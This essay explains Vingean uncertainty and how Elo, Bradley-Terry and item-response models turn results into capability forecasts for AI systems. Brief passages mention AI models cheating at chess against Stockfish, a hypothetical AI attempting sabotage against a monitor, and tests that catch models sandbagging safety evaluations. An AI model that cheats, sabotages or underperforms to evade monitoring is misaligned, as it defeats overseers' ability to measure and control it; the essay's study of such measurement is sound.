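# Forecasting what superhuman agents achieve without predicting how they act

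## How an outcome can be predicted when the moves cannot

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a more capable agent's individual actions but confident of the outcome they lead to. In the standard example, almost no one can predict a strong chess program's next move, but almost everyone is confident that it will beat its human opponent. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who ran into the problem when he tried to write about minds greater than his own.

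Chess players have long used ratings to quantify this kind of confidence. A rating is estimated from past results and used to predict future ones. In Elo, the best-known system, the difference between two players' ratings gives a forecast of the score between them. Researchers now rate AI systems in similar ways, and people cite those ratings in arguments about whether the systems are safe. Whether the ratings should be used this way depends partly on why such forecasts work.

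### Why the moves stay out of reach

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. If you could predict its move in any position, you could play as well as it did by making that move yourself. No ordinary player can play that well unaided, so no ordinary player can predict the moves. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a better player than themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the general rule that where a domain is too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

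A little help from a stronger player can raise a player's score substantially if it comes at the right moment. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) set equally strong engines against each other and let a far stronger one supply White with a few moves per game. Without help, White scored 0.51 on average, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. One well-timed move raised the average to 0.67, and four raised it to 0.91, but five strong moves at random points raised it only to 0.585. Keren notes that White would always win with help on every move. Much of the gap between a strong player and a weak one therefore comes from a few positions where the weak player would choose a clearly worse move.

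A reader's comment under the Arbital entry objects that Deep Blue is a program, so a person with pencil, paper and enough time could work through its calculations and get every move right. That is true, and the principle holds only for what people can foresee by their own thinking, without a machine and in the time a game allows. Yampolskiy presents the argument as an impossibility proof for any smarter-than-human system in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), but grants in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that statistical prediction can still do better than chance.

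How much better than chance someone can predict an agent's moves depends on who is predicting. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked four leading grandmasters to solve positions from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers picked positions that depended on ideas missing from human games. Individually, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 0%, 25%, 33% and 38% of the positions. After studying its calculations, they matched it in 42% to 58% of new positions built on the same ideas. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, so the percentages are rough, and ordinary positions would probably have been easier.

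### From predicting moves to predicting results

In a passage from *True Names and Other Dangers* that opens Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge recalls wanting to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the idea: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that once such minds exist, extrapolation fails and the world passes beyond our understanding. The idea now named after him is that we cannot foresee what such minds will do, without claiming that we can know nothing about them.

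In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways for an opponent to predict a chess computer's moves. One is to trace the machine's physics, which would be hopelessly laborious. Another is to follow its program, which Dennett called predicting from the design stance, but the best programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The third is to take the intentional stance, which means attributing a goal and some information to the machine, working out the most rational move, and expecting the machine to make it. Dennett thought such predictions "very precarious", partly because the opponent may be worse than the computer at finding the best move, which is the situation Vinge's Principle describes.

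Dennett still forecast moves, but in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, used an agent's goal to predict only the outcome. He imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell from the moves which man was stronger, so in any given position he would guess the same move for either. His belief that Kasparov was better therefore consisted of the probability he put on final positions in which Kasparov had won. He compared this to getting a lift to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot predict the driver's turns but is sure enough of arriving to get into the car.

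### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital illustrates this with a thought experiment. You play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down a probability for every legal move it could make. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities, so if you gave a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. In any position, your forecast for the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

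Someone who knows only the rules of chess might give each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. This forecast is well calibrated, since one move in 20 does get played, but it is almost useless. A RandomBlue that picks its moves with these probabilities shuffles pieces about and loses to a beginner, while Deep Blue wins as usual even though the forecast gives its moves the same probabilities.

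With unlimited computing power, our beliefs about the moves would determine our belief about the result. Multiplying the probabilities of the moves in a game gives the probability of that game, and adding the probabilities of all the games that end in a win gives the probability of winning. Anyone who did this calculation would have to expect the same result from Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Nobody can do it for chess, so we base our belief about the result on knowing that Deep Blue searches for winning moves while RandomBlue picks its moves by a random draw. Trust in an outcome without knowledge of the moves is also hard to formalise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that classical Bayesian decision theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of their beliefs, and that for such a reasoner, knowing that an agent will act rationally amounts to knowing what it will do.

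The difference is clearest when a move surprises you. If you expected Deep Blue to play x and it instead plays z, to which you had given a low probability, then it calculated a higher chance of winning for z than for any other move. You may have overrated x, but that alone would not explain why Deep Blue preferred z to all the other moves. Most likely z is better than you realised, and you should now expect the game to go worse for you than you did before the move. If RandomBlue plays z, it has randomly picked a move that you had good reason to think poor, and you should expect to win sooner.

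An earlier version of the experiment, in *Expected Creative Surprises*, used Yudkowsky's guesses about Kasparov. One reader replied that a random player built from Kasparov's own probabilities would be extremely strong. That seems right, and it leads back to Vinge's Principle, because RandomBlue gets stronger as the forecaster improves, and with a perfect forecaster it is Deep Blue.

Near the end of its first game against Garry Kasparov in 1997, in a position it was already losing, Deep Blue made a baffling move that ended the game at once. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that a bug had produced a random move, and that he had heard Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic in it. Campbell suspects that the move led Kasparov to overrate the machine and therefore to resign the second game in a position he could have drawn.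 Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, relayed a flat denial that the move had affected Kasparov, but agreed that he gave the computer the benefit of the doubt in the second game. On either account, a surprising move is evidence of strength only if there are independent reasons to think a competent search produced it.

### What the inference needs

Predicting the result without the moves requires a known goal, actions that can affect the outcome, and room for skill above our own.

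To predict the arrival, the airport passenger has to know that the driver wants to reach the airport, plans well enough and knows the city. In chess, the rules define winning. The system being predicted need not be very intelligent. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that one can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on. Another reader offered the pinball machine as a counterexample, since the ball's path is unpredictable but it ends up in the hole without any intelligence involved. A third gave what looks like the right answer. The probabilities of each bounce are enough to derive where the pinball ends up, but the probabilities of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict the result without also knowing that he is trying to win.

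Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) leaves no room for superhuman skill. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy, because the human can play perfectly too. He adds that this holds only while the agent cannot act outside the game, for instance by paying a bystander to attack its opponent. The same caveat applies to chess. Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser* that some AI models cheated when researchers set them to play Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes domains with room for skill as "rich", meaning that more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Hard problems are not always rich. If a problem has only one good solution and nothing nearby to guide the search, a far more capable agent may do no better than a person.

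In a game with room for skill, the stronger side can win without playing perfectly. Stockfish misjudges some positions, at times treating a dead draw as a win, but *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that it still crushes every human player.

Chaotic systems put pressure on the remaining condition, that actions can affect the outcome. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, considered a ball bouncing among three round disks near the top of a pinball table. Let the ball approach a disk of radius R with a small error db₀ in how far off centre it will strike. The curve of the disk turns this into an error in the angle of rebound. By the time the ball has crossed a gap of length L to the next disk, the error has grown to

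db₁ ≥ (2L/R) × db₀.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by about 240 million, so an error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can place or measure a ball more precisely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence can predict where the ball will be after twelve bounces.

A forecast that the better player will keep the ball among the disks for 30 bounces would therefore be worthless. But pinball does have experts. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on the flippers and aim it up ramps that bring it back, so that it spends little time where its motion is chaotic. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues more generally that if chaos made planning impossible, it would rule out human planners too, and that people can sometimes control a chaotic system without predicting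 it, as when rapid vibration holds a double pendulum upright. The calculation is still correct, but it limits only what skill can achieve by one method. Whether a more capable agent has another method depends on the task and has to be checked.

### Putting a number on it

A rating expresses the remaining confidence as a quantity. In the Elo model, if players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score against B is

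E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player's expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. An expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula depends only on the difference between the players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change its predictions. Each 400 points added to the difference multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

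| Rating gap | Ratio of expected scores | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | about 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, lists Elo ratings of 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and about 3549 for the engine Stockfish 14. With that 696-point gap, the Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 1.8 out of 100 games. The formula is less reliable for larger gaps. titotal calculates a 1 in 24,000 chance of personally beating Carlsen, but remarks that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. At such extremes, the most likely causes of an upset are things the ratings don't measure.

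The formula has no term for moves, openings, style or plans, so someone who doesn't know chess can use it as well as a grandmaster can. It requires two ratings estimated from earlier results, and it works only when one number per player is enough to predict the outcome, which is not always the case. Forecasts for AI agents can take the same form. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) defines P(IS) as the probability that an agent built on a given model will complete a given task, such as fixing a bug through a series of file edits, commands and test runs. The forecast is about the whole attempt, so it doesn't require predicting the individual edits.

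Predicting outcomes from ratings appeals to anyone who has to make a safety claim, which is a stated conclusion, with evidence, that a system will not cause a given harm in given conditions. Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring system is rated 400 points above the AI it watches, and concludes that the monitor will catch ten out of eleven sabotage attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratings came from contests with particular opponents and rules, and an AI attempting sabotage may not follow those rules. It is therefore unclear when such a number can support a safety claim.

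## Turning results into a rating and a forecast

When a developer rates its monitor 400 points above the AI it watches, the rating summarises a table of results. Those results depend on choices about what counts as catching a sabotage attempt, which AI systems make the attempts, and how much time, computing power and information each side gets. Changing any of these choices can change the monitor's rating.

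### Fixing the outcome, the opponents and the conditions

In the board game Hex, the first player to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex and rated them against one another. Each pair played 1,024 games and swapped colours halfway, because moving first is an advantage. Every program had the same search budget per move, which matters because a program with a larger budget could play far better without further training.

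For coding agents, the conditions include the scaffold, which is the program that gives a language model its tools, prompts and retries. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With one company's scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53% of the problems, its best result, while GPT-4o solved 26%, one of its worst. GPT-4o solved 38% to 39% with two other scaffolds. A rating based on such results therefore applies to the combination of model and scaffold.

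The table can also contain mistakes. Bulut found a run with a reported solve rate of 69.6%, though its detailed file marked every problem as unsolved. Another had a reported rate of 52.8%, but its file marked 89.8% of the problems as unsolved. Bulut dropped both and kept 166 runs. Leaving the two faulty files in made the estimated variation between particular pairings of model and scaffold more than five times as large.

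### Fitting the ratings

Chess organisations usually update ratings as new results come in, which suits players who improve or decline. For an AI system that doesn't change between games, analysts usually fit all the results at once with the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind Elo.

Let s_ij be the points that player i has taken from player j, with a draw worth half a point, and let E_ij be i's expected score under the Elo formula. The fit looks for the ratings that maximise

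ℓ = Σ [ s_ij × log E_ij + s_ji × log E_ji ],

where the sum runs over every pair of players. Without draws, ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the ratings gave to the observed results, apart from a constant. Confident mistakes cost the most. A win that the ratings put at 50% lowers ℓ by 0.7, while a win they put at 1% lowers it by 4.6. At the maximum, each player's expected total over all their games equals the total they actually scored, which is a handy check on the software.

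Since E_ij depends only on the difference between two ratings, infinitely many sets of ratings fit equally well, and the analyst has to pick one by fixing one rating as an anchor. Jones fixed perfect play at zero, with the help of MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9. On that scale, a rating of −400 means an expected score of one in eleven against a perfect player. Chess has no perfect player to anchor the scale, so a chess rating has meaning only within its pool, the players whose results against one another determine the ratings. If two groups of players have never met and share no opponents, we cannot work out from their results how far apart the groups are.

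### From a results table to a forecast

Suppose three chess engines have played two matches, with no draws.

| Match | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 | 64–36 |
| B against C | 100 | 76–24 |

A and C have never met. With so few matches, the fit can reproduce both scores exactly, and turning the Elo formula around gives the gap for each match:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses).

That puts A 100 points above B, and B 200 points above C. If we set C at 0, B is at 200 and A is at 300. By the Elo formula, that 300-point gap gives A an expected score of 85% against C.

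For the error range, the standard error of each gap is roughly

174 × √(1/wins + 1/losses),

where 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. This gives 36 points for the first match and 41 for the second. The two errors are independent, so we square them, add them and take the square root, which gives 54 points for the gap between A and C. A 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, from 193 to 407 points. A's expected score is therefore somewhere between 75% and 91%, which is a wide range after 200 games. Playing four times as many games would halve the range in rating points.

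The range is for A's average over a long series, and short matches vary more. Even if A's true winning chance is 85%, A will win every game of a ten-game match only about one time in five. The calculation also assumes that A's lead over B and B's lead over C add up to A's lead over C. More games in the same two matches would narrow the range but would not test that assumption.

### Why a perfect record gives no rating

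Suppose that A beats a fourth engine, D, by 20–0. The chance of this result would be 15% if A were 400 points stronger, 82% for a gap of 800 points and 98% for 1,200. The chance keeps rising with the gap, so no finite gap fits best, and any number that software reports depends on where it stopped searching.

The 20 wins do support a lower limit. An engine with an 86% chance of winning each game would win 20 in a row only 5% of the time, so A is probably at least 317 points stronger than D. To get a single estimate, the analyst has to add a prior, an assumption about which gaps are plausible before seeing the games. One simple prior adds an imaginary win for each side, which makes the score 21–1 and the gap 529 points. Adding half a win for each side instead gives 645 points. The 116-point difference comes entirely from the choice of prior. Similarly, catching all 20 of 20 staged sabotage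 attempts is evidence for a lower limit on a monitor's ability, but not for an upper limit.

### Tasks as opponents

Most AI systems don't play games against each other, but they do attempt many of the same tasks. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, treats each task as an opponent with a rating of its own. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of success is

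P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability and b the task's difficulty. This is the Elo formula in different units, and one unit of ability equals 174 Elo points. A system has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance on a task one unit easier.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a version with a second number for each task, its discrimination a, which replaces θ − b with a(θ − b). Discrimination sets how sharply success depends on ability. With a = 3, a system whose ability is one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 95% of the time instead of 73%. If a is close to zero, strong and weak systems do about equally well, and we learn almost nothing about ability from the task.

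Problems that no run solves cause the same trouble as perfect records in chess. Twenty-seven of the 500 problems went unsolved in all 166 of Bulut's runs, so the results put no upper limit on their difficulty.

Once the difficulties are known, systems don't have to attempt the same tasks. Bulut simulated a short test that chooses each problem to match the current estimate of a run's ability. After 25 problems, the test's prediction of the run's solve rate on all 500 was off by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 7.0 points for the raw solve rate on 25 random problems.

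A harder test is to predict a run before seeing any of its results. Bulut did this for 36 runs whose model and scaffold had appeared separately in the data but never together. The IRT predictions missed the solve rate by 7.4 points on average, and the 95% ranges contained the run's ability in 94% of cases. Averaging the same model's other runs did just as well, with an error of 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks on which more of the models had run in several scaffolds, IRT did slightly better, with an error of 4.1 points against 4.9 for the simple average.

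Even when the same pairing of model and scaffold was already in the data, the 95% error range for a new run contained that run's ability only 58% of the time. Runs with identical labels can differ in software version or number of attempts, and the range did not account for these differences.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, building on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025). The index can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as each model has at least four scores, although developers may affect which scores exist by reporting selectively. Anthropic has used a version of the index in its risk evaluations, according to an unofficial summary, *Epoch Capabilities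 Index (ECI)*.

The scale appears to have two anchors. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, with no error range for either. One anchor can't fix the scale when tasks have discriminations, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination changes no prediction. The second anchor fixes the size of a point by setting the distance between those two models, which came out in June 2024 and August 2025, at 20 points.

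In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. Two months earlier, it had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 in November 2025, so at that rate the best score would have reached about 168 a year later. If the scale has stayed the same, Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend. Some of that gap could be noise, since the error range for Gemini 3 Pro's score ran from 151.5 to 158.4.

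### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. People complete the tasks against the clock, and each AI model then attempts every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. For each model, METR fits the curve

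P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for a task and β is the steepness of the curve. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. This is the IRT formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the difficulty comes from timing people instead of from the models' own results, so the scale has a meaning outside the pool of models.

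*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A 27-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, not that the model itself works for 27 hours.

The exact horizons are much less certain than such figures suggest. METR (2026) estimated in March that its choice of about 230 tasks could make a horizon too high or too low by a factor of two. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The curve can also mislead, as in the early case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *How to game the METR plot*, that model solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but none of those lasting two to four. A smooth curve could not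 match both results, and it put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes. Only 14 task samples covered the whole range from one to four hours.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people who had failed at a task. These adjustments changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3, but changed the doubling time by no more than 10%. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, every log h shifts by the same amount and the growth rate stays the same, just as adding 1,000 points to every Elo rating changes no forecast.

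Changing the tasks can do more damage than that. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks in January, and most of the new horizons fell within the old error ranges. But *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems across the two versions and found that a doubling on the old tasks corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new ones, with a 95% range of 2.0 to 2.6. A difference like that makes progress look faster even though the models are the same. Seven systems are too few to be sure of its size, but any trend that combines old and new horizons has to allow for it.

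### Too many tasks and too few models

IRT was developed around exams that thousands of people sit, whereas AI benchmarks have far more tasks and far fewer test takers. In the simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the error in a model's estimated ability shrank with the square root of the number of tasks, but the error in the task parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models. A benchmark with 500 tasks and 20 models can therefore produce ability estimates that look precise while the task difficulties remain uncertain.

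Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four common fitting methods under 18,000 simulated conditions, using task and ability data from six widely used benchmarks. The traditional methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Real models' abilities often bunch together, so non-normal distributions are a realistic concern.

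A failed fit can be easy to spot. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes an attempt to fit IRT to results from 15 language models, although the usual advice is to have at least 200 test takers. The version of IRT with discriminations had not converged after 333 iterations, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. On the Rasch scale, a gap of 27 units would mean that the best language model almost never fails a task that the worst has an even chance of solving. The Rasch model, fitted to the same data, converged and did not change the ranking.

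Fits can also overstate how well tasks discriminate between models, which is harder to notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 tasks with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, those tasks kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. With priors that pulled extreme values back, they kept 68%.

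None of this rules out IRT for AI systems. *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, lists the good fit of IRT models to benchmark data among the field's successes. Jiang and colleagues recommend simulating results from the fitted model and checking whether a new fit recovers the original values. In Bulut's simulations of this kind, the recovered values correlated with the originals at 0.99 for abilities and 0.96 for difficulties. When few AI systems are tested, the Rasch form seems the safer choice, since Bulut's ability estimates hardly changed when he added discrimination parameters.

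### What IRT finds in safety tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the ability of 192 language models on each of eight safety benchmarks, counting the response that each benchmark rewards as correct. They then looked for common factors behind the eight abilities. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and concluded that no single safety ability could summarise the tests.

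Scores on two of the benchmarks of harmful requests correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. This strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness. An overall safety rating would therefore depend heavily on the mix of tests, since strict models would rank higher if it included more harmful requests and lower if it included more harmless ones.

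The fitted difficulties can also help identify models that behave oddly, whatever their total score, by failing easy items while passing hard ones. To imitate a system that changes its behaviour during tests, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be especially cautious on only some of the questions. A check for improbable answer patterns caught at least 80% of these cases, with a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. The researchers call this sandbagging naive, and a system that disguised its behaviour more carefully might leave no such pattern.

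### Forecasts for systems not yet built

A system that doesn't exist yet has no results to fit a rating to, so a forecaster has to predict its rating from something else, such as its release date, computing power or rating in another field.

Using the date means assuming that progress will continue at the same pace. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise each year, which would turn a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 into 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven working weeks. But the pace has changed before. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards, so a straight line fitted to the scores up to then would soon have given forecasts that were far too low.

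A surprise can also make a forecaster overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, although the comparison is rough because the tasks were harder.

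Jones's Hex study is a classic example of a forecast from computing power. He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and plotted the best rating reached with each amount of training. On every board, the ratings started on a plateau near random play, climbed steadily, and levelled off at perfect play. Along the climb, the fitted rating was roughly

rating = 510 × log₁₀(operations) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400,

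where perfect play is zero and board size is the number of cells along one side. With 10¹⁵ operations on a 9×9 board, the formula gives −620, an expected score of about 3% against a perfect player. Ten times the computing power raises this to −110, or 35%. Another factor of ten would give +400, but nobody can outplay a perfect player, so the forecast stops at zero and an even score.

Jones sums up the slope by noting that a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the time. Suppose instead that each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. The player with twice as many draws would then win exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones treats this agreement as a possible coincidence.

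Formulas fitted to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the error fell quickly as Jones included more board sizes. This is useful for forecasting because experiments that took little compute predicted ones that took much more. Applying the formulas to future programs assumes that those programs will use the same training method and that one rating is enough to describe a Hex player. A better algorithm would shift the whole curve. Jones also couldn't check the anchor on boards larger than 9×9, where MoHex no longer plays perfectly.

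The data for such a curve barely exist for today's leading AI systems. Costa collected public records on 62 systems up to August 2026. Forty-three had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both.

Another approach starts from a general rating, such as a model's Elo on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted a future model's Elo from its release date, then predicted its benchmark scores from that Elo. The method assumes that Arena ratings will keep rising at the same rate and that they will relate to benchmark scores in the same way for stronger models.

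Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a shape for that link. Let g be a system's general rating and E(g) its rating at one particular task. Then

- E(g) = E₁ when g is at or below a threshold g₁;
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂;
- E(g) = E₂ when g is at or above g₂.

A system with a general rating below g₁ cannot do the task at all. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general rating adds α points at the task. Above g₂ there is nothing left to gain, just as a perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot improve.

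Engels and colleagues tested the idea on Counting-to-21, a game where two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can force a win, because the opponent must leave a number from 17 to 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning numbers, so the first player can always win by starting with 1. The researchers had language models write programs to play the game, and used each model's Arena Elo as its general rating. As Arena Elo increased, the programs' ratings in the game were flat at first, then rose, then levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models didn't fit this curve, possibly because Arena votes reflect people's preferences as well as a model's capability.

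A game with such a simple perfect strategy was bound to have an upper plateau. In most tasks, nobody knows where g₂ lies or whether any system has come near it. Suppose g₁ is 1,000, α is 2, and the strongest model tested so far has a general rating of 1,200. If the climb continues, a future model rated 1,500 will be 1,000 points above the lower plateau. If the climb ends at 1,300, that model will be only 600 points above it. Both forecasts fit every result collected so far, yet they differ by 400 points, which is a factor of ten in the ratio of expected scores.

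## Checking whether one number can predict who beats whom

The forecast for engines A and C, which had never met, came from adding A's rating lead over B to B's rating lead over C. This assumes more than transitivity, which only requires that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Elo also fixes how often A should beat C. A rating lead is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of winning, so Elo assumes that A's log-odds against C equal A's log-odds against B plus B's log-odds against C, which is false in some transitive games.

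### A transitive game with the wrong favourite

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player games. In one of them, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time, so there is no cycle.

Player 1's 55% chance of beating player 2 corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, and player 2's 95% chance of beating player 3 corresponds to a lead of just over 511. If leads added up, player 1 would be 546 points ahead of player 3 and would win 96% of their games instead of 55%. No set of ratings can match all three results, so the fit matches only each player's total score. If every pair plays equally often, player 1 scores 1.10 points on average from one game against each opponent, player 2 scores 1.40 and player 3 scores 0.50. Player 2 therefore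 gets the highest rating, 77 points above player 1.

| Pairing | True chance | Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 beats player 2 | 55% | 39% |
| Player 1 beats player 3 | 55% | 71% |
| Player 2 beats player 3 | 95% | 79% |

Every forecast is off by 16 percentage points, and the first has the wrong favourite. More games would not help, because Elo gives these forecasts even when it has the exact winning chances. A figure less extreme than 95% can also produce the wrong favourite. If player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, Elo ranks player 2 first whenever player 2 beats player 3 more than 65% of the time.

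Player 1 beats every other player more often than not but does much worse than player 2 against the weakest player. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) distinguishes this weak kind of transitivity from a strong kind, in which the better of two players also does at least as well against every third player. If a game is strongly transitive and all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks the players correctly given enough games, but its predicted winning chances can still be wrong.

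### Cycles

Elo is even less useful for predicting results in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, another always paper and the third always scissors, each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. Elo therefore predicts even chances in every game, although every result is certain.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found a cycle among three Go programs. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used a network that estimates who is winning, won 70% of its games against another version, which used a network that suggests moves. The second version beat an older program, Zen, every time, but Zen won 60% of its games against the first version. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings, giving the second version a 59% chance against the first and the first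 a 58% chance against Zen.

Balduzzi and colleagues also give an exact test that covers both kinds of failure. Write g(A, B) for A's lead over B as calculated from their games alone. One set of ratings can reproduce the whole table only if

g(A, B) + g(B, C) + g(C, A) = 0

for every three players. In the three-player game above, the sum is 35 + 511 − 35, so it misses zero by 511 points.

### Giving each player two numbers

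A player with two numbers, u and v, is a point on a flat sheet. In what game theorists call a disc game, the chance that player i beats player j is

P = σ(u_i v_j − v_i u_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

If every v equals 1, this is the Elo formula with u as the rating. In general, the expression in brackets is positive when j lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from i around the origin, and i then beats j.

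If all the points lie on one side of the origin, the player furthest clockwise beats everyone, the next beats everyone but the first, and so on. If the points surround the origin, we can step anticlockwise from each player to one they beat until we are back where we started. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, apart from borderline cases, every such game is one of these two kinds. We can tell which by drawing the convex hull of the players, which is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. The game is fully cyclic if the origin lies inside the hull and fully transitive if it lies outside.

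Real games are rarely a single disc game, but any table of winning chances can be split into several. Bertrand and colleagues call this the disc decomposition:

1. Turn each winning chance P into log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). Swapping the two players changes only the sign, which makes the table skew-symmetric.
2. Split the table into a sum of disc games. A standard theorem guarantees that n players never need more than n/2 of them, and that the lists of u and v values in the different disc games are all orthogonal, meaning that if we multiply two lists entry by entry, the products sum to zero.
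3. Start with the largest disc game and check whether the origin lies inside its hull.
4. Add up the disc games worth keeping and use σ to turn the sum back into winning chances.

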